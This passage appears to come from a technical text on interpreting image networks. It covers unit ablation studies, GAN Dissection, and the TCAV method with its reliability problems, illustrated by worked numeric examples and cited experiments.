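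A unit's classification as meaningful or polysemantic depends on whether the inspector spots the common pattern. An inspector who missed the rails would have called that unit polysemantic. The method also bases its formulas on only the top 0.5% of activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into several ranges and looked for formulas in each. The method's search keeps only ten candidates at each step, so it may miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that is certain to find it.

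Mu and Andreas used the formulas to predict mistakes. One unit that strongly supports the class "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue, so they coloured the water in a photograph blue, and the prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on Places365 made the same mistake, which suggests a bias in the training images. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied. These tests show that the formulas can help people find a network's weaknesses. But changing an image alters many units at once, so the tests can't show how much of the effect passes through a particular unit. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

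### Switching units off

To test a unit's effect directly, researchers ablate it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

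One study set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and its importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

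Morcos and colleagues ran these tests to study why some networks do well on new images while others merely memorise their training data. When they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, accuracy fell faster as units were removed than it did in networks trained on the correct labels. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to these removals and made their units less selective. The researchers concluded that highly class-selective units may even harm performance, and that methods based on studying such units may be misleading.

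Much of the work on labelling units would look doubtful if individual units mattered little to the network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong way to measure this. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places365, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

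Overall accuracy is the average over 365 equally large classes, so even a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points. A few classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which makes the overall drop even smaller. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Each class has only 200 test images, so the largest loss in accuracy among 365 classes will reflect chance fluctuations. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random and removing rotated directions instead of units, and the largest losses were smaller. The classes that lost accuracy when units were removed also made sense given what those units responded to, which chance would not produce.

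The two studies agree on the measurements but disagree about what they imply. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that selective units matter no more than others for overall accuracy, but also found that a unit's selectivity predicts how much removing it hurts the worst-affected class. The result of Morcos and colleagues is a good reason not to use selectivity to decide which units a network can do without, but not a good reason to stop studying selective units. One would expect a bed detector to matter a great deal for bedrooms and very little for anything else.

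Class selectivity is also different from matching a concept. A snow unit may be active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountains, so its class selectivity could be modest even if it responded only to snow. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their results would apply to it.

### Removing small groups of units

If several units share a concept, removing one of them may understate how much the network depends on the group. Bau and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked units and tested the network on other images without retraining it.

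For the class "ski resort", the four most important units were ones that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is balanced accuracy, which gives ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski-resort photographs, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Removing 20 units therefore nearly eliminates the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affects its recognition of other scenes.

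The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the ski resort test for every class. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6%. The units with the best concept labels tended to be important to many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. This fits the idea that a snow or tree unit is a shared component, and is another reason not to treat class selectivity as a measure of how meaningful a unit is.

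The test does not show that any one unit is enough. The researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on the class, not by their labels, and needed far more than one to disable the class. Fong and Vedaldi's figure of about 16 units per object is similar, but it counts the units that help to locate an object rather than those needed to disable a scene class.

Removing a few units can substantially reduce a network's overall accuracy. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) ranks the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1, by their contribution to overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. This is consistent with the ski-resort result, because that experiment concerned units that matter to one class, while *Neuron Shapley* concerned filters that the whole network depends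 on. A smaller study, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), likewise found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular ones, and some for none.

### Whether networks need selective units

Ablation can only show what happens when a trained network loses a unit that its other weights have adapted to, not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, subtracted α times the units' average selectivity index from the usual classification loss. Training minimises the result, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it.

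Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. It raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further check suggested that discouraging selectivity in units reduced it in general, rather than moving it to other directions in the layer.

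These results are compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues measured. An ordinary network depends on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, but a network trained differently can be just as accurate without class-selective units. The earlier retraining of AlexNet on rotated activations had also suggested this.

Two findings are harder to reconcile. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but in which selectivity was mildly beneficial when many units were removed together. Redundancy could explain this, because a duplicate unit can compensate for the loss of another, but not if the duplicate is removed too. The second finding, from *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), is that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs,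 or passes through the training data. This appears to conflict with the claim that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, though Leavitt and Morcos had mostly not looked at how its importance changes during training.

### Units in image generators

A unit's effect can be seen directly in a network that produces images, whereas in a classifier it shows up only in the class scores. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in the generated pictures and compared the outlines with each unit's activation map. They then forced groups of units on or off and measured the change in the number of pixels showing, for example, trees.

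Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, and there are too many possible groups of units to test them all. The researchers therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly it was forced on or off, then adjusted the weights to affect the object as much as possible with as few units as possible. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned no alternative to chairs because having them defines a conference room. Such objects may also persist because more than 20 units produce them. In a generator of living rooms, for instance, 65 units in one layer matched sofas.

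The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues also reports results for a generator of church scenes. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is stronger evidence for the labels than the classifier results, because the researchers chose these units only by how well they matched trees, and removing them affected trees in particular.

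Still, removing the group of units left almost half of the tree pixels in place, and a single unit may not reliably predict whether an object will appear. In a model that generates kitchen images, one window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would have a large window, but the unit did not activate for many images that had one.

The effect of forcing units on also depends on where in the image it is done. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a spot on a building, the generator usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building. Switching on the same units to the same level in the sky or on a tree almost never produced one, apparently because later layers suppress a door where it doesn't belong. So even a group of units that causes doors to appear does so only in combination with what the rest of the network computes about the scene.

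The 2018 study also used ablation to repair generated images. The researchers looked through the top images for each unit and in about ten minutes found 20 units linked to visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. But the repairs can have side effects. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) shows a church scene in which removing more units shrank a stain but also degraded the trees and the church. It proposes reducing the units' activations across several layers instead of setting them to zero.

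## TCAV: measuring how much a concept matters to a class

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test whether a concept matters to a class, such as whether stripes matter to how a network recognises zebras. Linear probes and ablation don't answer this directly. The paper's method uses a classifier to fit a direction to examples of the concept, then calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. It doesn't need outlined photographs and doesn't change the network's weights.

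### Building a concept activation vector

To study stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations of one layer.

Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's output, a block of width × height × units, into one vector. For an image of the standard size, module 4a of InceptionV1 outputs a 14×14×512 block, so the vector has 100,352 numbers. Net2Vec gives each unit a single weight, but TCAV gives each unit a separate weight at every position, so it weights stripes in the top left corner separately from stripes in the bottom right.

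Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points towards the striped examples. In the invented two-unit layer, where stripes lay along (1, −1), the CAV would be about (0.71, −0.71).

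A classifier with 100,000 inputs can easily memorise a hundred or so images, so finding a CAV is no evidence that the layer represents the concept. Kim and colleagues tested the classifiers on held-out images. Accuracy was high for colours in every layer, while for objects and people it rose in the later layers, which fits the earlier probe results.

They also sorted photographs by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. The researchers point out that sorting can reveal biases in the example photographs. As evidence that a CAV captures its concept, though, three top images have the same weakness as a gallery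 of a unit's strongest activations. The researchers also optimised images to excite the CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and huskies, and the results looked right to them.

### From a direction to a score

Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, and let *h* be the function that the rest of the network applies to them to compute the zebra logit, the class score before softmax. If **v** is the CAV for stripes, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative:

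*S*(*x*) = lim ε→0 [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε**v**) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**

The gradient, ∇*h*, lists how fast the logit rises as each activation increases. Its dot product with **v** gives how fast the logit rises along the CAV. Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.004.

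To describe the whole class, Kim and colleagues take all the images *X* labelled "zebra" and count how many have a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

If 72 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.72. A score near 0 also indicates a relationship, because a step towards the concept then lowers the class score for nearly every image (or, in rare cases, leaves it unchanged).

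In the two-unit layer, the class score was the sum of the two units, so its gradient is (1, 1) for every patch. The dot product of this gradient with the stripe vector (0.71, −0.71) is zero. The derivative therefore correctly shows that stripes have no effect on the class score, which a probe cannot show.

A CAV fitted to a limited number of photographs will be slightly inaccurate. If it comes out as (0.72, −0.694), the sensitivity is 0.026 for every patch, and the TCAV score jumps from 0 to 1. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* that the sensitivity is positive exactly when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees. In the zebra example above, the angle is about 80 degrees, and the image counts as much as if the two vectors pointed the same way.

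Three invented concepts show how much information this discards:

| Sensitivities on 100 images | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on 72 images, −0.4 on 28 | 0.72 | 0.176 |
| 0.001 on all 100 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 5 on 60 images, −0.1 on 40 | 0.60 | 2.96 |

The concept with the highest score has the smallest effect, and the one with the lowest score has the largest. A TCAV score therefore measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, not how large its effect is.

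Kim and colleagues note that one could use a metric that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. *Concept-based Interpretability*, part of the documentation for the open-source library Captum, describes one that divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. This raises the third concept's score to 0.99, but the second concept still scores 1 because the ratio measures the balance between positive and negative effects, not their overall size.

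Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a worked example with real images, also reports magnitudes, which can exceed 1. It tests stripes on 50 zebra photographs, using integrated gradients (which average the gradient over a range of inputs) instead of the plain derivative. Two CAVs for module 4d, trained with the same striped images but different random ones, both scored 1.0, although their magnitudes were 2.20 and 1.08.

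In InceptionV1, only an average over positions and a weighted sum come between module 5b and the logits, so the gradient at 5b is the same for every image. Because TCAV counts signs, a single CAV at 5b must score either 0 or 1, and scores in between come from averaging over several CAVs. Comparing scores between layers is therefore risky, since a more extreme score in a late layer may partly reflect the simpler computation that follows it.

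The derivative also describes only a very small step. TCAV therefore measures how slightly more stripes would change the zebra score of a photograph that already shows a zebra, while ablation measures the effect of removing the stripes.

### Ruling out chance results

Even two sets of random photographs yield a CAV, which may have a high TCAV score by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a different set of random photographs. They then run a two-sided t-test on the scores to see whether their average differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

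The choice of 0.5 makes sense because swapping the concept set and the random set reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. If both sets are random, either order is equally likely, so the scores average 0.5. In the two-unit example, errors in the CAV would make the score 1 in some runs and 0 in others. If the errors tilted the CAV each way equally often, the result would usually fail the test. But if the striped examples were consistently brighter than the random ones, every CAV would tilt the same way and the result would pass.

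The researchers also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses tested, because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. They set this number to 2, so a significance level of 0.05 would become 0.025. This is lenient for a study that covers many concepts, layers and classes, because an average of two or three out of 100 tests would pass even if there were no real effects. Li recommends dividing by the number of concepts tested.

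Whether a score is significant also depends on the number of runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average must be about 0.75 to be significant with ten runs, but only about 0.53 with 500, which is barely above the score of a random direction. The runs also share the same concept photographs, so the test shows that a result does not depend on the choice of random images, but not that another set of striped photographs would give the same result.

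Kim's conference slides, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, describe a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs. Li describes the same procedure and recommends at least ten random sets. Code libraries treat the test as a separate step. In PyTorch Concepts, for example, *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* computes only the score, and the significance test is in an example script.

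The test removed at least one misleading result, a high score for "dotted" in zebras in module 4a of InceptionV1. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture. But passing the test does not mean that the network distinguishes a concept from similar ones. In an example Li takes from the TCAV code repository, both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed for zebras. That example used ten random sets of 50 images each and did not correct for multiple tests.

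### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To separate them, an analyst can train a relative CAV, which uses examples of the other concept in place of the random photographs. The classifier then has to distinguish brown hair from black hair, so features they share no longer help. With three textures, the analyst can train a classifier for stripes against dots and meshes combined, and likewise for the other two. Captum's example trained one classifier on striped, zigzagged and dotted images together, and stripes scored far higher than the other two in all three layers tested.

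A relative score depends on which other concepts are in the comparison. With two concepts, the CAV for one is the reverse of the CAV for the other, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Stripes could score 0.98 against dots because stripes raise the network's score for zebra or because dots lower it. One of the two concepts will normally score higher even if neither matters much. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on ImageNet classifiers, so "more important" in those results means more important than the other concepts in the comparison.

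### Fire engines, dumbbells and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet. They tested concepts of colour, texture, objects, gender and race, using images from Broden, ImageNet, a collection of face photographs and a search engine.

TCAV recovered some obvious associations, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because the researchers had no independent measure of how much the networks relied on red or stripes.

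Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts did. A quite different method had already pointed to the same association. In 2015, Google Research's *Inceptionism* showed images that a network generated for "dumbbell", and each dumbbell came with a muscular arm. It suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The 2015 images may have come from a different network than the one Kim and colleagues tested.

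The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron" when measured with TCAV. This is evidence that the apron score rises along a direction that separates photographs of women from the comparison photographs. It doesn't establish that the network represents gender as such, because the two sets of photographs may also differ in clothing, hair or setting.

For ping-pong balls, Kim and colleagues compared four racial categories and found that the class was associated with one of them. They presented this as quantitative confirmation of an observation in Stock and Cisse's *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), which looked for biases by selecting images that were typical and atypical of a network's predictions for a class. The association got stronger towards the end of the network, while stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues regard scores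 in late layers as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction, but the trend needs caution because late layers tend to produce extreme scores anyway.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) offers a plausible reason for such a link. Its method deletes pixels until InceptionV1 changes its prediction. To change a prediction of ping-pong ball, it had to delete parts of the players and their bats as well as the ball. The network was evidently using the people in the picture, so patterns in who appears in the training photographs could affect the class score, though the experiment did not test race.

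In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues made images that a network misclassified as zebras. They started with either random noise or photographs of other things and applied one step of the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the chosen class. The network classified 100% of the noise images and 99% of the altered photographs as zebras. But the TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebra images, so an unusual pattern of scores might serve as a warning. The researchers did not claim that this was a sufficient defence or report testing it against an attacker who also tried to imitate the normal scores.

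### A test with an approximate ground truth

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers built a dataset with three classes, zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and wrote a caption into each picture. A network could classify a picture by its content or by its caption. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

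The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have learned to use the picture, while one whose accuracy collapsed had relied on the caption. For TCAV, they trained an image CAV on each class's pictures and a caption CAV on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

The TCAV scores followed the accuracy results closely. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the image concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy on uncaptioned pictures rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score of the image concept rose too.

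This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the score tracks what a network uses, because the result could have contradicted that claim. But it covers three classes and four networks, and the paper describes the match only for cabs and cucumbers. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that classifies uncaptioned pictures accurately may still rely on captions when they are present. A picture and a printed word are also much easier to tell apart than, say, a person's gender and their clothes.

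The researchers tested whether people could get this information from saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a class score. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% caption noise. Each worker saw maps from only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, workers looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a 10-point scale, and rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

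Workers shown the saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the concepts or chose the wrong one. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more than the picture in the network trained with perfect captions, but the picture mattered more. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

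The study is good evidence that these two kinds of saliency map are a poor way to answer this question. It does not compare them directly with TCAV, because no group of workers answered the same questions from TCAV scores. TCAV also had an advantage because the researchers specified which two concepts to compare and applied it to a whole class of images, while the workers had to draw a general conclusion from four.

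### A doctor's reading of a medical model

The last application was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can damage sight, from photographs of the retina. Its accuracy was 85%, according to Kim's slides. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. The researchers made concepts from these signs and asked a medical expert which belonged to each grade.

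For grade 4, where the model was accurate, the TCAV scores agreed with the expert's judgment. They were high for the signs she considered relevant and low for one she considered irrelevant.

For grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did HMA, the paper's term for a broader group of aneurysm signs that is more common at grade 2. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and Kim and colleagues saw the high HMA score as consistent with this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

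Her reading is reasonable, but the score does not fully explain the mistake. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that HMA tends to raise the grade 1 logit, which on its own would make the model more likely to choose grade 1. To push an eye from grade 1 to grade 2, HMA would have to raise the grade 2 logit by more. Showing this would require measuring the size of both effects on the misclassified images, which a TCAV score for grade 1 does not do.

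The agreement at grade 4 also rests on the judgement of one expert. The paper does not report testing whether changing the model's use of HMA made the errors less common. The case therefore supports the modest claim that TCAV can express a model's behaviour in terms a specialist can recognise and dispute.

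## How far concept activation vectors can be trusted

A TCAV score depends on the network and on the analyst's choice of random images, concept photographs, fitting method and layer. Later studies examined these choices separately. Some of the resulting errors shrink with more data, but others persist, and a significance test doesn't catch those.

### Variation between runs

A CAV changes slightly when it is fitted with a new set of random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept images fixed, fitted the CAV many times with different random images, and added up the variances of its components. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this total falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images in each run. In experiments with 10 to 300 random images per run, this held for InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and several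 other networks, including models for text and tabular data.

In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same even as the CAV became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to images whose sensitivity is zero or very close to it. Because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, a tiny error in the CAV can flip the sensitivity of such an image from positive to negative.

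The two-unit layer from earlier sections is an extreme case. Stripes have no effect on its class score, so small errors in the CAV could give half of the runs a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The variance would then be 0.25 whether each run used 50 random images or 50,000. Averaging the scores of 25 runs would reduce it to 0.01.

The best way to use a fixed number of random images therefore depends on whether the analyst needs a stable TCAV score or a stable direction. With 2,000 images, fitting 20 CAVs on 100 images each and averaging their scores gives a more stable score than fitting one CAV on all 2,000. If the analyst needs a stable direction, for example to correct a model, each fit should use as many images as possible.

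### The choice of images

Repeated runs average out the luck of the draw, but not a bias in the pool from which the images come. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this dependence mathematically. The simplest way to compute a CAV is to take the average activations of the concept images and subtract the average activations of the non-concept images. The expected result is

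**v** = **μ**_concept − **μ**_other

The non-concept images therefore affect the direction as much as the concept images do. Using more of them gives a more precise estimate of **μ**_other, but doesn't make **μ**_other a more suitable baseline.

Changing the fitting method may not help much either. FastCAV, which subtracts the average of all the images instead, gives exactly the same direction when the two sets are equally large. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that someone can manipulate a CAV to produce misleading TCAV scores.

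The accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV can depend on the comparison images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for clinical signs such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the comparison, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

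But the new CAVs had a different problem, because those with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. The researchers suspect this happened because the two concepts had the same comparison images, since the pattern disappeared when they used random images instead. The formula above makes this plausible, because both vectors would then contain the same −**μ**_other.

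Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because one set was too inaccurate and the other apparently did not represent the concepts in its labels. The scores still looked convincing, because many were consistent across layers and irregular signs scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect.

The choice of concept images can change a CAV just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted two sets of CAVs for the same 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, one using images from ADE20k and the other using images from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, the labelled dataset used in Network Dissection.

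| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | Accuracy with Pascal (AUC) | Accuracy with ADE20k (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |

AUC is the chance that the CAV ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, but the average similarity between the two versions of each CAV was only about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). A CAV's accuracy on held-out images from one collection is therefore weak evidence that training on another collection would produce a similar CAV.

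Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the mix of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data. The problem also affects Network Dissection. When they applied it to the same network, 60 of the 123 units they labelled got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

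They also questioned whether networks really use the concepts in an explanation to recognise classes. In one experiment, the concepts used to explain "bathroom" included toilet, shower and bathtub, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network can't recognise a bathtub reliably, it is unlikely to be using bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they measured how hard the classes were to learn with a network trained on the scene labels, but tested the concepts with a linear classifier on top of a network trained on ImageNet.

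### Detecting a concept and moving along it

Even with ideal images, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. TCAV takes its direction from a classifier trained only to separate images of the concept from other images, but the sensitivity is meant to describe how the model's output changes when more of the concept is present.

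Suppose the activations of a two-unit layer are

**a** = *s*(1, 0) + *d*(1, 1)

where *s* is the amount of the concept and *d* is the amount of a distractor, meaning anything else that varies between images. The concept raises only the first activation, while the distractor raises both. Suppose also that the class score is equal to the second activation. Four images might then look like this:

| Image | *s* | *d* | Activations | First − second | Class score |
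|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, weak distractor | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Concept, strong distractor | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| No concept, weak distractor | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| No concept, strong distractor | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The first activation alone isn't enough to detect the concept, because the distractor changes it too. Subtracting the second activation cancels the distractor and leaves exactly *s*, so (1, −1) is the perfect detector. But adding the concept to an image moves its activations along (1, 0), which doesn't change the class score.

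A CAV that points in the detector's direction is (0.71, −0.71) after scaling to length 1. The gradient of the class score is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is −0.71 for every image and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would conclude that the concept consistently lowers the class score, when it has no effect.

The error arises because a step along the detector adds the concept but also removes the distractor, and removing the distractor lowers the class score. A step of (1, −1) from (1, 1) leads to (2, 0), where *s* = 2 and *d* = 0. More random images would only make the wrong result more consistent, so it would easily pass the significance test.

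The problem didn't arise in the earlier two-unit layer because the striped patches differed from the plain ones by (1, −1) on average, so the detector and the direction of movement were the same.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed pattern-based CAVs to solve this problem, building on earlier work on brain imaging. An ordinary CAV comes from a classifier that predicts the concept label from all the activations together. A pattern-based CAV reverses this and predicts each activation separately from the label. If *t* is the label and *A* the activations, the vector is

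**v** = cov(*A*, *t*) / var(*t*)

With only two labels, present and absent, this simplifies to the difference of means. In the four-image example, the average activations are (3, 2) with the concept and (2, 2) without it. Their difference is (1, 0), as it should be, and the sensitivity of the class score is zero.

Classifier weights and a difference of means also respond differently to scale. If someone multiplied one activation by 1,000, a classifier without a penalty on its weights could divide the corresponding weight by 1,000 and make the same predictions. The CAV would then have a much smaller component along that activation, even though the concept now changes that activation the most. In a difference of means, the same component would grow by a factor of 1,000.

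To test this on real networks, the researchers needed a known concept direction. They added a timestamp to some skin-cancer images and brightened some hand X-rays, then compared the activations of each image with and without the change. They also used synthetic pictures of birds in which they could replace a single body part. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, the most common type of classifier for this purpose. The classifier CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, a trade-off consistent with the two-unit example.

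For the birds, each class differed from the others in only one body part, so an accurate network had to use that part. The researchers measured how far the TCAV scores were from 0.5. On a VGG-16 and an EfficientNet, pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 for every class, while classifier CAVs fell short. On a ResNet-18, all the methods reached the maximum. A score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so this measure doesn't check the direction of the effect. It also can't reveal false positives, because every concept in the test mattered. The best evidence on false positives is a separate two-dimensional simulation in which the model ignored the concept. The pattern-based CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero every time, while the classifier CAV's result depended on the distractor's angle.

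A difference of means also has no settings to tune. In an experiment with tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time.

### Correlated concepts

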